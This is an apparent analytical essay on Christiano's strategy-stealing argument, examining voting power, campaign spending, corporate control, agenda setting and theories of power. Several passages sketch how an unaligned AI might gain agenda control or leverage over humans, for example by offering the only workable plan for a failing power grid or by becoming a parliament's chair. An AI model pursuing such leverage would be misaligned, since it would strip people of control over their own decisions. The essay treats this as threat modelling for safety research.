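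Duties also limit how the holder of an office can use it. A judge can leave her own house empty or give it to a friend, but she has to hear the cases that reach her court and decide them according to the law.

Selling an office is now usually a crime. In 2008 Rod Blagojevich, the governor of Illinois, had the sole right to fill the Senate seat Barack Obama was leaving, and he tried to trade the appointment for money or a job. A federal court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison, a sentence President Trump later commuted. But until 1871 British army officers could buy their commissions, and the official price of a lieutenant colonelcy in an ordinary infantry regiment was £4,500. An officer who retired could sell his commission to recover the money, so his rank was closer to a flexible resource than a modern colonel's is.

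An office also has no value outside its institution. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its factories and mines passed to new owners, but the presidency Mikhail Gorbachev had held ceased to exist.

These obstacles also apply to an unaligned AI, which faces a further one because the law reserves offices for people. In 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, but the decree made him responsible for it. An AI that wanted the powers of an office would probably have to work through a human who held it.

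### A share of votes is not a share of power

A vote gives its holder influence only when it is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the outcome. This complicates treating votes as a resource, though they seem easier to treat that way than offices because an institution can distribute them in any proportion.

The six founding members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had different numbers of votes in its Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

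Under this rule, Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference because, as *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains, every other member had an even number of votes. The other five countries' votes in favour therefore always added up to an even number. If they came to 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If they came to 10 or less, Luxembourg could raise the total to no more than 11.

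The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power by counting such cases. For each member, it counts the winning combinations of yes votes that would lose if that member alone changed sides. If member $i$ has $\eta_i$ of these, its share of the power is:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

Luxembourg can be left out of the count because its vote never matters. That leaves seven winning combinations:

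| Countries voting yes | Votes | Countries that could defeat the proposal by switching |
|---|---|---|
| The three large ones | 12 | All three |
| The three large ones and Belgium | 14 | The three large ones |
| The three large ones and the Netherlands | 14 | The three large ones |
| All five | 16 | None |
| Two large ones, Belgium and the Netherlands (three versions) | 12 | All four |

France is pivotal five times, in the first three rows and in two of the three versions of the last. Belgium is pivotal three times, once in each version of the last row. The three large countries have five each and the two middle-sized ones have three each, for a total of 21. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) get the same counts by algebra in *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices*. The budget shares below come from *Brexit* (2018), a study of voting power in the European Union.

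| | Share of the budget paid | Share of votes | Share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each large country | 28% | 4/17, or 23.5% | 5/21, or 23.8% |
| Belgium and the Netherlands, each | 7.9% | 2/17, or 11.8% | 3/21, or 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 0.2% | 1/17, or 5.9% | 0 |

Luxembourg's share of the votes was about thirty times its share of the budget, but this gave it no power. If a proposal had needed 11 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg would have been pivotal whenever two large countries and one middle-sized one voted yes. Repeating the count with that quota gives each large country 22.2% of the power and each of the other three 11.1%, so Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium with half the votes.

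Luxembourg had more voting power in the real Council than in the textbook example. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the 12-vote rule applied by itself only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. For other weighted votes, at least four countries also had to agree. The three large countries had enough votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

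Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also worked closely together. If they had decided their position by majority vote and then cast their five votes as a bloc, each would have had the same power, because any two of them could decide how the bloc voted. When France boycotted the Council's meetings in 1965 and 1966, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks that ended the crisis and helped arrange a compromise that gave every country an informal veto over matters of vital national interest. The Banzhaf index does not measure these kinds of influence because it assumes that members vote independently and that every combination of votes is equally likely.

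A veto can make a member's power differ even more from its share of the votes. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members with one vote each, and a resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. Each permanent member is pivotal in 848 combinations of votes and each elected member in 84. The ten elected members together therefore have slightly less Banzhaf power than China alone, although they cast two thirds of the votes.

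### What a majority can do

Under simple majority rule, a bloc with 51% of the votes wins every time, so its Banzhaf index is 100% and the index of everyone else is zero. Christiano remarked that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, and voting is the obvious way to do that. Humans with 99% of the votes could forbid an unaligned AI from buying power stations, even if the AI were better at running them.

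The human groups would have to vote together, though. Suppose that each of the 99 human groups and the AI has one vote, and that a proposal needs 51. If the humans split into blocs of 50 and 49, a proposal can pass with the votes of both human blocs, the larger bloc and the AI, or all three. A voter or bloc is pivotal if the proposal would fail without it. The larger bloc is pivotal in all three combinations, and the smaller bloc and the AI are pivotal in one each. By this measure, the AI has a fifth of the voting power with 1% of the votes, as much as the bloc of 49 human groups.

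Even a bloc that needs no help from the AI may use its majority against other humans. Fifty-one human groups could vote to take the property of the other 48. Humans as a whole would still own 99% of everything afterwards, even though 48 groups had lost their property.

Many institutions guard against this by requiring more than a bare majority for important decisions, which makes it easier for a small group to block them. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to get past a determined opposition, so 41 senators can block a law that 59 want. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation therefore needs fewer senators on its side than the people who want to regulate it.

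### What campaign money buys

A rich group that wants a public office normally has to persuade voters, and it can spend heavily and still lose. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and won only one contest, in American Samoa.

Donations to people who already hold office don't seem to buy government contracts reliably. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American companies donated so little, given how much government decisions are worth to them. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained. In 2000, defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. If donations reliably bought contracts, every large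 company would make them, but 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, didn't have a political action committee, the kind of fund through which companies make such donations. Only 4% of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit of $10,000.

The simplest explanation is that donations don't buy much. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations changed how members of Congress voted. In about three-quarters of the tests, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero or in the wrong direction. The researchers then ran their own test using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. By the usual method, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a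 Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When the researchers compared each member's scores only with that member's scores at other times, the effect of money disappeared. They concluded that most people give to politics for much the same reasons as they give to charity.

Donors might also want access to officials before a bill reaches a vote. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available to the donors three to four times as often. A meeting is much less than a vote, but it lets a donor argue for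 changes to a bill that voting records would not show.

Money spent on persuading voters seems to do little in general elections, which fill most important offices. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in these elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Early contact also sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded by election day.

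The AI industry tried both kinds of contest in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First, which got half of its money from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, wants more government oversight.

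According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But a donor can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

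The most expensive failures were in states where Republicans normally win. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) reports that a group close to Leading the Future put $4.8 million (NDTV Profit says $4.1 million) into Senator Darline Graham's campaign in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. The money wasn't enough to prevent these losses, though nobody can say how the candidates would have done without it.

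Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The result fits the idea that money matters more in primaries, but not the idea that the bigger spender wins. The victory also lost the group a further $25 million donation, which Brockman cancelled after complaints from OpenAI employees.

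Backing a winning candidate does not give a donor control of the office. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. The funders could not take their money back, and Donalds had to answer to voters. In the NDTV Profit exit poll figures, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

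### Companies, where control has a price

Companies are the main exception to the rule that votes cannot be bought. Most shares carry a vote, and whoever buys more than half of them can usually choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive. In October 2022 Musk completed his purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion, and within days he dismissed its top managers and became its only director.

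The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales estimated what buyers pay for this kind of power in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004). They looked at sales of large blocks of shares that gave the buyer control of a company, and compared the price per share in the sale, $P_b$, with the price of ordinary shares on the stock exchange just after its announcement, $P_m$. If the block is a fraction $s$ of all the shares, the value of control as a proportion of the whole company's equity is:

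$$\text{value of control}=\frac{s\,(P_b-P_m)}{P_m}$$

If someone pays $15 a share for 30% of a company whose other shares trade at $10, the premium paid for control equals 15% of the value of the company's equity. Across 393 such sales in 39 countries, the premium averaged 14%, with national averages from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. It tended to be higher where the law protected small shareholders poorly, because a controlling owner could divert more of the company's money to himself. The premium therefore measures mainly what a controller can take from the other shareholders, and could greatly understate what control of an AI company is worth to someone who cares how its systems behave.

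Founders can sell most of a company's shares and still control it if the shares they keep carry more votes. In a company with 100 million shares, for example, the founder might keep 10 million that carry ten votes each and sell the public 90 million that carry one vote each. The founder would then own 10% of the company and have 100 million of its 190 million votes, or about 53%. Mark Zuckerberg has had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of its shares.

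Votes that cannot change the outcome have almost no market value. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two classes of publicly traded shares, one with votes and one without. The two have usually sold for nearly the same price in recent years because the founders control more than half of the votes.

This matters for Christiano's argument because he doesn't want an aligned AI to pursue profit alone. In the discussion under his essay, he said the instruction he had in mind was both "Make me money" and to make sure that the user would "remain in control of that company and its profits". An AI could follow this instruction by starting a company and keeping a majority of the votes, as Zuckerberg did. It couldn't do so by buying Meta's public shares, however much it spent, unless Zuckerberg agreed to give up his majority.

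OpenAI separated money from control more completely. In November 2023 a nonprofit's board governed the company, and investors had no say in choosing its members. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November the board exercised its right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

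The directors' votes gave them little power over OpenAI's work if the staff were about to move to Microsoft. The staff had no votes, but they could take their skills with them. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving. Their threat to leave worked because OpenAI could not replace them. A similar revolt would be weaker at a company where AI did most of the research.

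OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025 but kept ownership separate from control. At the time, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation) held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. An investor who bought more shares than the Foundation would therefore get a larger part of the profits but could not appoint any directors. How independently the Foundation will use its power over the board is less clear, since nearly all of its own directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

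### How officials control other people's resources

Using an office to direct resources is much easier than using resources to gain an office, although the official doesn't come to own the resources. Taxation is the most familiar method. In December 2017 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 for a law that cut the federal tax on company profits from 35% to 21%. A company's owners could then keep $79 of every $100 of taxable profit instead of $65, a gain of more than a fifth. A later Congress could reverse the cut by an equally narrow vote.

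Officials can also reduce what a resource is worth by forbidding its sale. In April 2025 the US government told the chip maker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip for that market to comply with earlier export rules, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August the government said it would grant licences in return for 15% of the sales revenue. Its power to refuse licences let it demand this share without buying a stake in the business.

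A more recent example comes from Texas, where the resource was a connection to the electricity grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid that serves most of the state, and no more could connect until the audit was finished. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and about 90% of those requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The grid's operator, ERCOT, postponed its first joint study of how much power each project could have.

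The order came days after many developers had paid to take part in that study. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that most large projects had until 24 July to put up $50,000 per megawatt as security, or $50 million for a 1,000-megawatt site. Under the draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), a developer who withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained after paying the utility's costs, which is at most $10 million for a site of that size. The audit also required developers to disclose who controlled each project and what public money it had received, and those who refused would get no connection.

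Abbott did not need to match the developers' wealth or understand their business plans to stop them all with a letter. A rival company with as much money as the developers could not have done so. Such authority could help a human majority restrain an unaligned AI, provided that people who share the majority's aims hold the relevant offices at the time.

But the office's limited authority also limited the order. It did not apply to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, and it might not apply to data centres that generate all their own power. Developers could also build in another state.

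On 21 September Abbott added a pause on environmental permits for data centres. The permit pause ended by 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, but by 28 November there was still no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT has until 10 December to file its findings, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. ERCOT has provisionally put 204 projects, requesting a total of 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category and excluded 373 others from the study. A developer may therefore have the land, the chips and a building permit but no grid connection.

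In November, voters elected the Democrat Gina Hinojosa to replace Abbott, after a campaign that drew on unease about data centres. His authority over the grid will pass to her without payment when she takes office in January 2027, but the developers will still own their land and chips.

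## Agenda control: deciding what is decided

A committee chair may have only one vote, or none, and still decide which proposals the other members vote on and in what order. This is agenda control, and Christiano treats it as an exception to his argument. He concedes that in a parliament with obscure rules, someone might gain influence through a manoeuvre that nobody else can copy. Strategy-stealing might then work only for groups that can set up another parliament.

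International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the manipulation of parliamentary procedure as one of the most effective and least visible ways to erode democracy. A government can, for example, bury the opposition's bills or cut a debate short. Some of the advantage of such manoeuvres comes from knowing the rules better than anyone else, and a rival with a capable AI system could soon match that knowledge. The rest comes from being the chair, which is much harder to copy.

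### How the order of votes changes the result

Imagine a committee of three that has to choose between options x, y and z:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, although each voter's own preferences are perfectly consistent. If the committee compares two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can get any result by choosing which option to hold back:

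| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | y | y against x | x |
| z against x | z | z against y | y |
| x against y | x | x against z | z |

The voters have equal voting weight, but the chair chooses the outcome.

Voters who look ahead can defeat this plan. In the first row, voter 2 ends up with x, her last choice. If she votes for z instead of y in the first round, z advances and beats x. But a chair who expects this can change the order. When everyone looks ahead, the winner is the option that beats the one held back until the second round, so a chair who wants x holds back y.

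McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, generalised the problem to decisions with more than one dimension, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. A chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless there is a policy that no majority would replace. Such a policy exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged in an unusual way, such as symmetrically around a central point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, relaxed the assumption about distance, requiring only that preferences be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can even end at a policy that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

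The chair may not be all-powerful, because the chain might be long and its steps might look very odd. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that moving a vote towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably lead to fairly central results. Rules can also prevent the circle. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time. If members vote on schools alone and then on roads alone, the middle position can win each vote.

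Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to have, and they were in a position to shape the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club had one meeting in which to choose by majority vote. Plott and Levine used the agenda to try to get the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. They then tested the method on committees in a laboratory and concluded that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not claim to know how wide that range is.

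An invented club of nine members shows how a harmless-looking question can do this. Four members want small planes, three want large ones and two want a mixture. The mixture is everyone else's second choice, and the two who want it prefer large planes to small. The mixture would beat small planes by 5 to 4 and large planes by 6 to 3 in direct votes. But if the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, the seven members who want a single size say yes. That eliminates the mixture, and large planes then beat small ones by 5 to 4. The four who wanted small planes get their last choice, which they could have avoided by answering no.

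### Why foresight may not protect voters

If the flying club's members had all had good AI advisers, they might have foreseen where the first question would lead. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) found that foresight often gives voters no protection. In the paper's model, the chair makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds and can adapt each one to the result of the last vote. A proposal that passes becomes the plan in force, which the chair can then propose to change.

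Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo are due to share $100, and a chair who has no vote wants as much of it as possible. She has three rounds, each proposal needs two votes, and all amounts are in whole dollars. She can proceed like this:

| | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $32 | $33 | $35 | $0 |
| After round 1 | $33 | $34 | $0 | $33 |
| After round 2 | $34 | $0 | $1 | $65 |
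| After round 3 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $97 |

Each proposal gives two of the voters a dollar more than the plan it replaces, so short-sighted voters pass all three. Voters who correctly foresee the final outcome pass them too. Cleo votes for the first proposal even though it takes away her $35. If it failed, the chair would use the two remaining rounds to move from the original plan to one that gives Ann $34, Bob nothing and Cleo $1. If it passes, Cleo ends up with $2 and Bob with $1, so both do better by voting for it.

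Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. If she can attach payments to a decision, this condition holds under any voting rule that gives no voter a veto, and three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. Without payments, the condition almost always holds in the standard model if the decision has at least three dimensions. A chair whose decision has fewer dimensions can therefore gain by bundling other issues with it.

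Christiano argued that an aligned AI needn't copy a rival's plan if it can plan equally well. Ann plans as well as the chair but still loses her $32, because only the chair can make proposals.

The model leaves out some of the voters' best defences. If Ann, Bob and Cleo could make a binding promise to reject everything, they would keep the whole $100. The deadline matters too, because in other models that Ali and colleagues discuss, unlimited reconsideration severely limits the chair. Real voters might also replace a chair who treated them like this. Still, the model helps explain some of what happens in Congress. Ali and colleagues cite research finding that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority.

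### Take it or leave it

A chair who can make only one proposal can still do well if voters dislike the alternative. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, called the setter, who wants to spend as much as possible and needs a majority to approve the budget. Only the setter can put a budget on the ballot. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law.

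Assume that the median voter decides the result and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If his ideal budget is $m$ and the fallback is $q$, the highest budget $E$ that the setter can get is:

$$E=\begin{cases}2m-q & \text{if } q<m\\ q & \text{if } q\ge m\end{cases}$$

If the voter's ideal is 5 and the fallback is 2, the setter gets 8, because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is. If the fallback is 0, the setter gets 10. If it is 5, the voter already has what he wants, so the setter can't get more than 5. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more he will accept to avoid it.

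The exact numbers depend on the symmetry, but Romer and Rosenthal showed that as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces what the setter can get. The decisive voter need not be the median one. In their example of three people voting on a new bridge, each person is decisive for some condition of the old bridge.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if an official may impose some tax without asking them. In the example above, letting the setter spend 4 without a vote reduces the final budget from 10 to 6. For the same reason, they warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their spending from nothing, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

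School budgets in Oregon provided a good test. A district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based largely on what it had spent in 1916 plus 6% a year. A base of $10,000 in 1916 would have grown to nearly $250,000 by 1971. A district with no base could raise nothing without a vote. Many districts could not run their schools on the amount allowed, and in a few, schools closed for several months because budget votes failed.

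*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes in 1971. Its estimates supported the setter model. Earlier work had found that the threat was strongest where the fallback budget was too low to keep schools open. Voters who overlooked state grants also approved higher spending, partly because they thought the fallback was worse than it was. But the officials' power was limited. Only 69 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, and four needed four attempts.

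A later change in the law provides more convincing evidence, because districts with a small base in 1916 may have differed from the others in many ways. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Officials still wrote the proposals, but voters had less to lose by rejecting one.

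The setter model fits some places better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York school districts and found that large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted.

An Oregon resident as rich as the school superintendent could not have put a rival budget on the ballot. An unaligned AI might gain the superintendent's kind of control without holding office if it had the only workable plan for repairing a failing power grid. People would probably accept worse terms the longer the power was off. A human majority could protect itself without copying the AI's strategy by preparing a tolerable fallback in advance, as Oregon did.

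### Issues that never reach a vote

The chair can also prevent a vote altogether. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) criticised political scientists who looked for power only in visible decisions. The next year, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, they used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

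It is hard to tell a suppressed issue from one that few people care about, but comparing similar places can help. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary's economy, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power helped keep the issue off the agenda even though the company did little. If he was right, a company with the same amount of money but no factory in Gary could not have had the same effect.

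A more recent case involved the US House of Representatives, whose Speaker largely controls which bills come to the floor. In 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson resisted a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His control of the agenda spared members a public vote on the bill for months. But a majority of members can force a vote by signing a petition, and in November the petition reached the 218 signatures it needed. The House then passed the bill by 427 to 1. Many who voted yes had not signed the petition, and some probably voted yes only because they didn't want to be seen voting no.

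However, a chair can win every vote without having much power. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept hardly controls it. Agenda control is greatest when the chair can get something passed that the members would not have chosen from a full list of options.

### Ninety-nine groups and one chair

Christiano's 99 groups can divide money and land among themselves, at least roughly, but a parliament whose members are divided into 99 groups still has only one chair. If the AI, or someone working for it, becomes chair, each human group has as many votes as before, but none can do what the chair can do.

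The groups and the AI could draw lots for the position, but the AI would have a 1% chance of deciding everything. Taking turns is not necessarily fairer. Ali and colleagues mention a model of pork-barrel politics in which the right to propose passes from one legislator to another, and whoever proposes last is effectively a dictator. With a hundred turns, the last chair could therefore have effectively all the power and the other 99 none.

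Setting up another parliament has worked at least once. When the French Estates-General met in May 1789, the Third Estate represented about 98% of the population and had about half the deputies. But if the three estates voted separately, as they had in the past, the clergy and nobles could outvote it two to one. In June, after weeks of argument over procedure, the Third Estate's deputies declared themselves the National Assembly and invited the others to join them. Ten days later the king told the deputies who had not yet joined to do so.

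The deputies succeeded because they claimed to speak for almost the whole country, and because the king was short of money and could not rely on his troops. If one of 99 groups had met alone, everybody else could have ignored it. Christiano's remedy may work for a large majority, but only if the majority acts together. The groups would also have to agree on who chairs the new parliament.

Members who stay in the old parliament to change its rules must still get their proposal onto the agenda. In 1910, Speaker Joseph Cannon chaired the House Rules Committee, which could block attempts to reduce his power. George Norris, a rebel in Cannon's party, had a resolution to remove him from the committee but no way to bring it to a vote. That March, a census bill got priority over other business on the ground that the Constitution requires a census. Norris claimed the same privilege for his resolution,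 because the Constitution also covers the House's rules. Cannon ruled against him, but the House overruled Cannon and passed the resolution by 191 votes to 156.

The objection is right that a rule change has to get onto the agenda, but a determined majority can sometimes get around this requirement. How easily it can do so depends on whether the old rules stay in force when new members arrive. The House adopts its rules afresh every two years. Shepsle (2016) explains that, on one theory, the Senate is a continuing body because its members have never been replaced all at once since its early days, so its rules stay in force until senators change them. On that theory, a new majority has to use procedures that earlier majorities wrote.

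Expert knowledge helps in such fights, but the expert may not be neutral. Each chamber of Congress has a parliamentarian who advises on what the rules allow. Gould notes in the Yale Law Journal that the majority party's leaders appoint the parliamentarian, though the job has always gone to a former deputy or assistant. An AI system might know the precedents better than any parliamentarian, but the chamber would not have to follow its advice.

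### AI systems that draft and filter the options

AI systems have begun to do some of the work that comes before a decision. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write and amend its laws. The same year, the Scottish Government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and officials who checked the results found that they largely matched their own. This suggests the tool is accurate, but ministers may never hear about a complaint that is left off the list, and the trial did not test whether a different list of themes would change their decisions.

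These systems could matter beyond parliaments, because many bodies take a series of votes to narrow down their options. *No Way Out* (2025), a paper on how such procedures can be manipulated, gives academic committees, international negotiations and boardrooms as examples. In any of these settings, an AI assistant that wrote the shortlist would have some agenda control even if people cast every vote.

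If every member had a loyal AI assistant, knowing an obscure rule would give little advantage, because everyone's assistant would have read it. A member with no staff could draft a bill as good as the chair's. Assistants could also warn their users about questions like the one that eliminated the mixed fleet. They might negotiate an agreement to reject the chair's proposals, although each user would be tempted to break it if the chair offered her a little more.

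Easier drafting makes the queue of bills waiting for a vote longer. Suppose a parliament of 500 members has time for 300 votes a year. If each member writes two bills, 30% of the bills can get a vote. If AI lets each member write 200, only 0.3% can. Somebody has to choose those 300 from 100,000 bills, and no member could check the choice without also relying on an AI system.

The chair would also have an assistant. Forty-two of the Oregon districts lost their first budget vote, partly because officials didn't know exactly what voters would accept. An assistant that predicted votes accurately would let an agenda setter ask for almost the highest budget that could pass. The assistant's loyalty to the chair would make this worse for everyone else.

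Loyal assistants would probably let more people write proposals, but concentrate power in whoever chooses which proposals get a vote. Rules that let members force a vote, like the discharge petition in the US House, could prevent much of that concentration, provided that the petitions don't also become too numerous to read.

The companies that supply the assistants could gain agenda control as well. A member who asks for the five best options on housing may have no opinion about which five she should see, so an assistant can be loyal to her and still regularly leave some options out. If most members use the same model, the same options will be missing from most of their lists, and perhaps nobody in the chamber will think to propose them.

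## Whether influence can be treated as a resource

The strategy-stealing argument ends with human groups holding 99% of the influence over the future. That figure is meaningful only if influence behaves somewhat like a physical commodity. A group must be able to own influence, split it, store it and combine it with another group's. The total must also be fixed, so that one group can gain only what another loses. The six tests for a flexible resource applied similar conditions to money and land, but influence can come from money or land without being the same kind of thing.

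*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an online essay, treats influence as a resource more openly than Christiano does. It compares a hypothetical quantity called power, all of which humanity now holds, to money in an investment fund. Someone who has $100 and accidentally gives a rival $50 still has half the money. But if the rival triples its money every year while she only doubles hers, the rival has 60% of the total after one year and 98% after ten. She can avoid this by copying the rival's investments.

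Later the essay concedes that power is different for different values. For example, an AI's power might increase if all humans were dead, while humanity's would not. A dollar amount, by contrast, does not depend on its owner's goals.

Philosophers also disagree about whether power is a resource. The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer power* contrasts the view that power is a relation between people with the view that it is a resource, like water or money, which a society can distribute justly or unjustly. It names the political theorist Susan Moller Okin as a prominent supporter of the resource view, which is popular among feminist writers on inequality. Most of the best-known political scientists to write about power have treated it as a relation.

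### Power over whom, and about what

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl defined power by saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn off a road does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

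He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

$$M=p_1-p_2$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and $p_2$ is the chance if A doesn't. Suppose the Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 10% chance otherwise. The president's power over the Senate in this matter, by this means, is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$.

The number $M$ describes one actor, one respondent, one method and one kind of response, and may be quite different if any of them changes. Dahl distinguished it from what he called the base of power, such as the president's veto, charm or ability to hand out jobs. The base is "inert, passive" until somebody uses it. People can own a base and sometimes sell it, but $M$ describes a relation between two parties, so the president can't store it.

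Such numbers are also hard to add up. Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the people who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought that deciding who had more power required treating the two relationships as comparable, and he knew of no satisfying way to combine the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability into a single scale. If nobody can rank a professor against a police department, it is hard to see how anyone could say that a group with influence over Texan building permits and another with influence over French school lessons together hold 2% of the world's influence.

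$M$ can be negative. Dahl imagined a father whose requests that his son stay home and mow the lawn always cause the son to go swimming instead. A politician whose endorsement makes her friends lose votes has this sort of influence. But she can't own a negative amount of a resource, unless it is something like a debt.

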